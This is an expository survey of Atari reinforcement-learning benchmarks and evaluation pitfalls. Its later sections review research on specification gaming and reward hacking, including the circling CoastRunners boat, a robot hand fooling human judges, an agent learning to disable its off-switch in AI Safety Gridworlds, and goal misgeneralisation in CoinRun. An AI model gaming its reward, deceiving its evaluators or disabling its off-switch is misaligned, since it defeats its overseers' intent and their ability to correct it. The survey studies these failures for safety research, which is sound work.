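Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to defeat memorisation. At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the previous action continues instead of the new one. Most agents hold an action for four frames, so a new action is ignored completely only about 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). But the frame on which it takes effect varies between playthroughs, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

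The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists the scores for random play.

| Game | Random play | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
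| Freeway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had scored twice as much as DQN in Space Invaders, but sticky actions reduced it to roughly the level of random play in all five games. DQN's scores hardly changed, so its success evidently came from reacting to what was on the screen rather than from memorisation.

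Researchers had tried other remedies. Mnih and colleagues started each test of DQN with a random number of idle steps, but after that the game was as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one wrong hop can send the player over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can usually avoid this by releasing the joystick before it lands near the edge.

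### Settings that change the score

Machado and colleagues found that research groups were comparing scores obtained under different rules. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Some reported the score of the best version of the agent during training, which hides how unstable the training was. In Centipede, for example, one agent reached a high score early and then lost most of its skill. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training.

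Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these recommendations, which included sticky actions and the use of all 18 joystick actions in every game. They measured its scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules was about 1.8 points, so the change of rules mattered nearly as much as Rainbow's six improvements to DQN. They could do only one training run for most games, so both figures are rough.

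Scores also depend on the time limit, which is five minutes per game in some papers and thirty in others. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily with time, so the longer limit gives it about six times as many points. Toromanoff and colleagues also noticed that in Atlantis and Video Pinball, several leading agents had almost the same score as each other. All of them had survived until the time ran out, so the small differences in their scores meant little.

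Some scores are wrong because of faults in the software. In Asterix, the score resets to zero when it reaches one million, and the emulator sends a reward of minus one million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore get a lower recorded score than a weaker one.

Castro tested several such choices on DQN. DQN's results changed a great deal depending on how many frames it skipped between actions, how many past frames it received, whether losing a life ended the episode, and whether it could choose from all 18 actions or only the useful ones. He also compared DQN with Rainbow on different selections of games and found that the selection could change which agent did better. The length of training can also change the ranking. A new method tested briefly on ten games may therefore rank differently than it would on all 57.

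The ALE team tuned methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, a precaution that has also become less common. Castro observes that researchers now often tune and test on the same set of games. Machado and colleagues had already found papers in which researchers chose separate settings for each game. A high score obtained that way partly reflects the researchers' search for good settings, which they would have to repeat for a new problem.

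### Too few training runs

If researchers train the same algorithm twice on the same game, they get two different agents. Each network starts from different random weights, explores differently and so learns from different experience. One run may do much better than the other by luck.

The obvious remedy is to train many times and average the results, but this takes a lot of computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of 50 games would take a single graphics processor more than 1,000 days. Since DQN, most papers have used five runs or fewer.

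To measure how much luck affects results on the 100,000-step Atari test, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They then drew small samples from these runs and treated each sample as a separate paper's results. The medians varied widely between samples, and some published medians were far from what a typical set of runs would give. A reliable median in this test needed 50 to 100 runs.

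Two of the five algorithms were DER, the version of Rainbow with settings chosen for 100,000 steps, and CURL, whose published median was higher. The CURL results used maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues used maximum scores for DER too, it did far better than the published CURL results. When they scored both algorithms the same way, they found strong evidence that DER was better.

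Agarwal and colleagues recommended replacing the mean and median with the interquartile mean (IQM). To calculate it, researchers put the scores from all runs on all games in order, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Suppose an agent trains once on each of eight games and gets these human-normalised scores:

0%, 10%, 20%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 150%, 5,000%

The mean is 676%, nearly all of it from one game. The median is 70%, halfway between the two middle scores. The IQM is the average of 20, 60, 80 and 90, which is 62.5%. If the highest score doubled, the mean would almost double too, but the IQM would stay the same. If the three lowest scores fell to zero, the median would not change, while the IQM would drop to 57.5%. The IQM also varies less than the median from one set of runs to another, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a real improvement.

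Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting a range instead of a single figure. A computer randomly redraws each game's runs many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the IQM each time. The range is the middle 95% of the results. When they applied this method to well-known agents, some supposed advances became doubtful. Distributional learning, one of the six parts of Rainbow, was considered much better than DQN, but their ranges overlapped considerably once DQN had a newer optimiser.

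The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, so an agent can fail completely at Montezuma's Revenge and a dozen similar games without affecting the result. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 100%, counting any score above 100% as no shortfall. In the example, the gap is 42.5 percentage points. Recent agents looked less impressive by this measure because their gains had come mostly on games where they already did well.

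### The human in "superhuman"

In most Atari papers, 100% is the score of one DeepMind games tester who had two hours of practice per game. Some people have played these games for decades. Toromanoff and colleagues collected the world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps them. On a scale where the tester scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%.

The table shows DQN's 2015 scores normalised in two ways, first with the tester's score as 100% and then with the world record.

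| Game | DQN | World record | DQN relative to tester | DQN relative to record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video Pinball | 42,684 | 89,218,328 | 2,539% | 0.03% |
| Breakout | 401 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Pong | 18.9 | 21 | 132% | 95% |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 621,535 | 121% | 0.3% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 999,999 | 26% | 0.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 290,090 | 13% | 0.7% |

The two standards give nearly the same result in Pong, because nobody can score more than 21. They differ greatly in Video Pinball, where DQN was most superhuman by the usual measure but achieved only about one three-thousandth of what the best human has achieved.

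This comparison puts DQN at a disadvantage because it had five minutes per game, while record holders played for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the time limit and trained a stronger agent, Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with a newer form of distributional learning. It beat the world record on four games. Its median score was 3.1% of the way from random play to the record, compared with 2.8% when it had half an hour, so lack of time was clearly not the main problem.

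Some of the agents' weaknesses came from the way they were trained. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single large reward at the end, but reward clipping turns any reward into 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the next. River Raid gives points for shooting fuel containers, but a player who flies over them can refuel and stay alive longer. A person would know what fuel is for, but the agents did not learn to refuel and died early.

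Go-Explore's record in Montezuma's Revenge was one of the advances made by later agents. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculates that Agent57's mean score is 126% of the world record, though a few games with enormous scores can account for most of that mean. An agent that Fan helped to develop leads the comparison with 154%.

Fan argues that an agent should be called superhuman only if it also learns as quickly as people do. Agent57, which needed decades of play, falls far short of that. Fan's standard is stricter than the usual one in Go, where people call AlphaGo superhuman because it beat the best players, however many games it needed to learn. Atari agents did not meet the Go standard either. A score above 100% shows that an agent beat one capable player who had little practice, while a world record is the best of many attempts by enthusiasts. A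 typical experienced player would probably score somewhere between the two.

### Levels the agent has not seen

Researchers test Atari agents on the same games the agents trained on. Sticky actions vary the timing of play, but the mazes, enemies and colours stay the same. A high score therefore gives little information about how well an agent would play a slightly different game.

OpenAI researchers built two benchmarks to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen. In CoinRun (2019), the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another. Researchers later also used CoinRun to test which goal an agent had learned. Procgen (2020) uses generated levels in 16 different games. For Atari, Machado and colleagues made the original difficulty switches and game modes available in ALE,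 so that an agent can learn one version of a game and play another.

These benchmarks have the same statistical problems as Atari. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on Procgen, they estimated how often each new method would beat the one it was supposed to improve on, on a randomly chosen game from the set. The estimate was only 50 to 70% for several claimed improvements, and for one it was 40 to 50%, which is no better than chance.

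New levels can show that an agent has learned too narrowly, but rarely what it has relied on. If an agent fails on a level with different walls, enemies and background, any of these could be the cause. To find out which, researchers need to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

### HackAtari: making the games easier

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari, a tool that changes Atari games by altering the console's memory as they run. In Kangaroo, for example, it can remove the monkeys that attack the player. Many earlier robustness tests had made games harder, which makes people do worse too. Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that make a game easier, where a player who understood the game should do at least as well as before.

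One example is their version of Pong with a "lazy enemy". In the ordinary game, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball even while the ball is moving away from it. The lazy opponent stays still after each shot until the ball is on its way back. The ball, the agent's paddle and the scoring are unchanged. The opponent is easier to beat because it starts moving later and may have further to go.

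Suppose an agent has learned to match the height of the opponent's paddle, and the opponent hits the ball diagonally from near the top of the screen towards the bottom. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball down, so the agent copies it and arrives in roughly the right place. The lazy opponent stays at the top, so the agent does too, and the ball passes below it. A person who watches the ball would hardly notice the change.

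The deep RL agents did much worse against the lazy opponent, which fits the earlier finding that their performance collapses when the opponent is invisible. The lazy opponent is the better test in one respect, since an agent facing an invisible paddle might fail simply because the picture looks strange. With a lazy opponent, every image could also occur in the ordinary game, and only the paddle's movement is different.

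Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 games, using agents trained with several algorithms and network designs. The agents learned the original game and then played the simplified versions without further training. People also played both versions. (The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 and 160 in others, and either 30 or 32 variations.) The researchers averaged the results across each game's variations before calculating the IQM, so that games with many variations would not count for more. The agents' scores fell heavily on the simplified versions, across algorithms and designs, while people's did not.

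The human participants had a lifetime of experience with balls, ladders and enemies, while each agent had seen only one game. Nothing in the agents' training favoured watching the ball over watching the opponent's paddle. The result is therefore weak evidence that neural networks cannot learn to play Pong as people do, but it is good evidence that a near-perfect score does not require playing that way.

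This also limits what Atari scores can show about goals. One of the clearest signs of pursuing a goal is changing methods when circumstances change. A benchmark that always presents the same game gives an agent few chances to do this, and a fixed habit that suits the game will score as well as a real attempt to win. As with the invisible opponent, the failures on simplified games do not prove that the agents had no goal, but they do show that a high score is not enough to conclude that an agent understood the game.

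### JAXtari: rewriting the games

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its memory, so it can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions are fixed in the game's code. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in a modern programming framework for *JAXtari* (2026). Researchers can now move the ladders, change how characters look or turn a bonus into a penalty with a few lines of code.

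The rewritten games are also much faster, because thousands of copies can run on one graphics processor alongside the agent. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, or in less than 17 minutes if it receives the positions of objects instead. At that speed, a researcher who suspects that an agent relies on a shortcut can change the game, test the agent and train a new one on the same day.

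Delfosse and colleagues tested this on 15 games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular RL algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They trained PPO three times on each ordinary game, then ran it on modified versions. Its scores fell in most cases and rose in a few. In several games, an agent that learned from pixels failed when the characters looked different but the rules were the same.

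To check their versions, Delfosse and colleagues had one AI agent compile the rules of each game from the manuals and ALE's documentation, and another compare those rules with the new code. People then played the old and new versions side by side. PPO learned at a similar pace in both and found some of the same shortcuts. The researchers still did not expect an agent trained on the original game to work in the copy, because small differences in timing can be enough to disrupt its play.

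Researchers have to choose how to modify a game, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change its aim or the best way to play it. If a bonus becomes a penalty, an agent that still collects it has failed to adapt to a new task, as one would expect without further training. The lazy opponent in Pong is more informative because the aim is unchanged and the old way of playing would still have worked if it had been based on the ball.

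### How the benchmark shaped research

Castro thinks that Atari drew researchers away from explaining how their agents learn, and adds that papers without a new record became easier to dismiss. One result, in his view, is that RL is harder to apply in practice. It has succeeded outside games, but nearly always with a team of specialists, because nobody can reliably predict which settings and methods will carry over from a benchmark to a new problem.

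The same criticism applies to AI more widely. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by Koch and Peterson, who argue that benchmarks encouraged a scientific monoculture. If researchers can publish in prestigious places only by beating the best existing score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". They point out that several once-popular approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, and they partly blame benchmarks that suit deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that commercial interest in AI breakthroughs makes the problem worse, because scores are then used to justify profitable claims.

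It is difficult to tell how much of this the benchmarks caused. The older methods may have faded mainly because deep learning worked better on problems that people cared about. Benchmarks can also help an unfashionable method that scores well. DQN's Atari scores won over a field that had largely distrusted neural networks. Methods lose out when the score doesn't measure their advantages, such as being easy to understand or coping with changes to the game.

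Castro suggests that researchers keep using Atari, but study results game by game, state all their settings and use the scores as clues to how an algorithm behaves. He considers ALE well suited to this because most researchers know the games well enough to judge whether a result makes sense, and they can compare it with years of earlier results. The games are also varied, and researchers have extended the set with two-player games, partly hidden screens and continuous joystick control.

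He also argues, as the ALE team first did, that games by outside designers are free of experimenter's bias. He adds that researchers who write their own tests may reward the wrong thing by mistake. This is a real advantage, but outside designers made only the games. RL researchers decided how many frames to skip, how to clip rewards, when to end an episode and which 26 games to include in the 100,000-step test, and those decisions can change which method wins.

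ALE was still the most widely used RL benchmark in 2026, according to Delfosse and colleagues, and researchers had begun to try language models on it. Some people think the success of language models has made research on video games irrelevant. Castro replies that those models depend on decades of academic work by people who did not have chatbots in mind.

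## Agents that scored well and did the wrong thing (2016 to 2022)

An agent can also score well by the stated measure while failing to do what its designer wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. From 2016, game-playing agents became the standard examples of it. They also became standard examples of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended.

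### The boat that kept circling

The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

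The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

An invented calculation shows how a loop like this can beat finishing. Suppose a boat gets 100 points for finishing, which takes 300 steps and ends the episode. Alternatively, it can circle forever and get 3 points at the end of each 30-step lap. At the start, finishing is worth 100γ³⁰⁰, and circling is worth

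3γ³⁰ + 3γ⁶⁰ + 3γ⁹⁰ + … = 3γ³⁰ / (1 − γ³⁰)

| Discount factor γ | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.997 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| 0.999 | 74.1 | 98.5 |

Finishing is better only at the middle value of γ. At 0.99, the finish is too far away to add much to the return. At 0.999 it adds more, but so do dozens of later laps. Doubling the bonus to 200 would make finishing better in all three rows, but with γ at 0.9999 circling would win again, by about 998 to 194.

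The boat's training therefore worked, in the sense that it produced a policy with a high return. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues that the fault was misalignment rather than a lack of ability. Taking part in the race is easier than finding the loop, so a weaker agent might have missed the loop and raced as intended.

Dung uses "goal" in a minimal sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. In this sense, the boat had the goal of scoring points. But its behaviour, like that of the Pong agents, does not show that the network represented points or planned to get them.

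Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses the boat as a teaching example, with discussion questions for students. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also lists the incident and classes it as a failure after deployment, even though it happened in an internal test.

### A bug in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, to train networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and had each play one game. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the best ones more weight, to make the network for the next round.

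In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, and finishes a level when every cube has changed. One network learned to lure an enemy off the pyramid by jumping off when the enemy was next to it. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

Another network found a bug. After finishing the first level, it hopped about seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink and awarded close to a million points before time ran out. The trick was unreliable, and the network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. It averaged 263,242 points, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

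Evolution strategies make it especially clear that a network can be selected for scoring points without pursuing them. The networks received no information about which hops had earned points, and the program used only each copy's total score to decide which copies to combine.

### Collecting examples

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a wider audience to about 60 such cases that DeepMind researchers had gathered. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

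Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether such behaviour is a problem depends on the purpose of the experiment. An unexpected way to score is a good sign when testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has solved the problem it was given, but it is a failure if somebody wants the blocks stacked. They also say that better algorithms make careful task design more important, because a weaker algorithm may never find the loophole.

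They present the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, or giving extra rewards for steps towards a goal. But OpenAI used CoastRunners' own score as the reward, as Atari researchers do, rather than designing one. So even a score written by professional game designers can be a poor measure of what people want from a player.

A list of striking cases cannot show how common specification gaming is, because nobody collects the agents that behaved as intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* treats the problem mathematically, calling a substitute reward unhackable if raising the expected return on it can never lower the expected return on the true one. If policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so useless for training. This is because such policies can change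 gradually in any direction, and some small change will raise one return and lower the other. The result does not establish how large the loss would be or whether training would lead to it. If only a limited set of policies is possible, useful unhackable pairs exist.

### From amusing failures to a research programme

Six months before OpenAI published the boat example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They thought that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents, and they wanted problems that researchers could already test. Their running example was an office cleaning robot:

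- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn what people want although they can check only a little of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learns to clean an office and then has to work in a factory.

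Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond careless mistakes. One is that designers often reward something that usually accompanies success. For example, a robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. As evidence, they cited RL agents that exploited glitches to win video games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes their list of safety problems as commonly cited, but compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects that the list does not adequately address.

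*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems of this kind into small games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. Each game has a reward the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The two differ in four of the eight problems.

One of these games contains an off-switch. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends at 100 steps. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the off-switch.

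Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12 (these lengths are invented). The direct route earns 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. The detour always earns 38. An agent trained on reward should therefore learn to take the detour and disable its off-switch. The hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption, and in those the direct route is better, by 42 to 38.

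Being switched off would lower the agent's score, as it would for Omohundro's chess robot, and in this game, unlike in Go, the off-switch is one of the squares. The agent doesn't need to know what a switch is. Episodes in which it steps on the button earn more reward, so training reinforces that step as it would any other that raises reward.

The incentive also depends on how the agent is trained. If an interruption temporarily overrides the agent's actions instead of trapping it, Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions, because it computes its targets from the best next action. SARSA, the method behind the first ALE agents, uses the next action actually taken, so it can learn to avoid them.

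Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow and A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. After some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score in the games where the two differed. The researchers expected this because the agents had no information about the hidden score. They acknowledged that the test could seem unfair, but argued that designers of real systems will also leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of the same grids to test language models.

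### Learning a reward from human comparisons

If it is hard to write down a good reward, people might instead judge what the agent does. The difficulty is that an Atari agent takes millions of steps, and nobody can judge them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training a second neural network, the reward predictor, to estimate what people would approve of. Three processes run at the same time:

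1. The agent plays, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's play and picks the better clip in each pair. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit the choices so far.

The predictor gives each step of a clip a reward, r̂. The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

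P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

Training reduces the loss

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

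where the sum covers all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. A surprising choice therefore changes the predictor more.

Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, averaged their estimates and mostly showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one mistaken answer would not distort the predictors.

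The researchers tested the method on the seven Atari games from the first DQN paper. The agent did not receive the score, and a black patch hid it on the screen. The judges were contractors who played each game for five minutes before comparing clips of the agent's play, each under two seconds long. In Pong, for example, their instructions were to favour clips where the agent knocked the ball past its opponent and mark down clips where it let the ball past its own paddle. With 5,500 comparisons per game, or roughly five hours of work, they judged less than 1% of the agent's play.

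The researchers also ran versions where a program compared the clips by checking which had scored more. With 3,300 of these comparisons, agents performed almost as well as agents trained with ordinary RL in Beam Rider and Pong. They learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout.

Human comparisons usually worked about as well as automatic ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the real score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by luck, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so some of these differences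 may be due to chance.

The method could also teach behaviour that no score measured, because the goal came from the people judging the clips. After about 1,300 comparisons, an agent in Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

### Exploiting the learned reward

A learned reward can also be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Krakovna and colleagues list a task in which an agent was meant to grasp an object with a robot hand. The agent instead held the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it.

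*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem in nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made automatically. This worked better than imitation alone in at least seven games. In Pong, where the expert lost by an average of 8 points, the agents won by about 19.

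The researchers then took reward predictors from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones, whose predictors had been updated throughout training. As the new agents trained, their predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues trace this partly to timing. Their predictors matched the real score well over long stretches of play but less well over a second or two. If a predictor gives reward just before a valuable event, for example, an agent might learn to keep approaching the event without ever reaching it. While people are still providing comparisons, they can mark such behaviour down as soon as it becomes common. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a reward predictor in advance as one defence against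 reward hacking, but warned that giving up later corrections might create other weaknesses, as happened in these experiments.

Human judges also introduced errors. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could get more reward by missing the ball and then getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which do not reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive.

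Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward predictor was no longer updated, and concluded that continued feedback effectively prevented it in Atari games. Most of that feedback came from a program that had access to the real score and made no mistakes. More comparisons would not have corrected the robot hand if its human judges kept mistaking its position for a grasp.

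### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases, the fault was in the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can do the wrong thing even when the reward is correct. The paper used CoinRun, the benchmark with generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching the coin, which is worth 10.

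The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They distinguish it from ordinary failure, in which an agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. It also differs from the boat's behaviour, because the boat earned much of the reward it trained on, while the CoinRun agent missed a reward it could easily have collected.

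During training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same result, so the reward could not favour either. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, which was to let an agent keep learning in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent received no reward information in those levels but still learned to go for the coin.

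*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed even though it could observe its past rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. Although reward had shaped the agent's behaviour, it kept following the new partner despite repeated penalties. These results count against Dung's statement that the reward function determines an RL agent's goals.

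### A wrong goal or a learned habit?

Shah and colleagues define "goal misgeneralisation" so that an agent needs no internal representation of a goal, although the name suggests that the CoinRun agent had one. The agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other task. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would qualify.

Langosco and colleagues tried to narrow down what the agent had learned. Its training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates the return from each situation. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent trying to reach the most highly valued place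 should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. This fits a habit of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall or the end of the level.

They also used a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule, which the test calls a device. For the first explanation, the test calculates

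p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) × prior(R)

Here R is a possible goal, prior(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and p(path | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. A similar sum over possible rules gives p_device. If p_agent is larger than p_device, the path counts as goal-directed.

On a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that paths leading to a moved goal's old position were goal-directed. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it gave about 7%. But a script had generated these paths, and the rules in the comparison could respond only to the square directly ahead. A rule that also used the agent's position could steer it to a fixed square without representing a goal, so the result depends on which rules the test includes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible goals to compare are hard to choose, and that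 the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent.

A more practical approach is to create situations in which a habit and a goal lead to different actions. The end of a CoinRun level is always to the right, so in the ordinary game a habit of moving right looks the same as a goal of reaching the end. Researchers could build levels in which the agent has to go left for a while to get round a barrier. If it did so without having practised on such levels, a simple habit of moving right could not explain it.

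Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner in mazes it had not seen before. Each maze required a different route, so a fixed direction or memorised sequence of moves would not have worked. This is better evidence than the CoinRun result that an agent was heading for a place, though it could still have done so without planning a route. Finding out whether it planned would require examining the network's internals, as Bush and colleagues did in later work on Sokoban.

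## AI as a reward maximiser: the theory and its critics (2014 to 2024)

The best-known arguments for expecting advanced AI to be a goal-maximising agent made little use of Atari results. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that most earlier writing on the dangers of such AI relied on abstract concepts, particularly from older AI research, without connecting them to modern machine learning. The works they cite include books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, which treat game-playing programs quite differently from each other.

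### Bostrom and Russell on game-playing agents

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reviewed programs for twelve games, from checkers to Go. Atari is not on the list and DeepMind is not in the index, although he thanked two of its founders for discussions. These omissions are probably due to timing, since the first DQN paper had appeared only in December 2013. The 2016 paperback still had no entry for Atari.

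Nick Bostrom drew a cautious lesson from games in *Superintelligence* (2014). People had once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He based his case for viewing AI as a goal-maximising agent on philosophical arguments he had published in 2012, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the book as imposing rigour on existing ideas rather than as deeply original. Others made the connection with Atari, as in Scientific American's article about the book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, which mentions algorithms that learned Atari games by trial and error.

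Bostrom discussed reinforcement learning as a possible way to give an AI good values, and rejected it. As a program learns backgammon, he wrote, its estimates of which positions are useful improve, but its final goal does not change. Insofar as it has one, that goal is always "to maximize future reward". He defined the ideal agent of this kind by a rule that resembles AIXI's:

best action = arg max_y Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × P(future | past, y)

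The sum covers every possible future from the present step, k, to the agent's last step, m. P is the probability of each future if the agent takes action y. The rewards r are part of what the agent observes.

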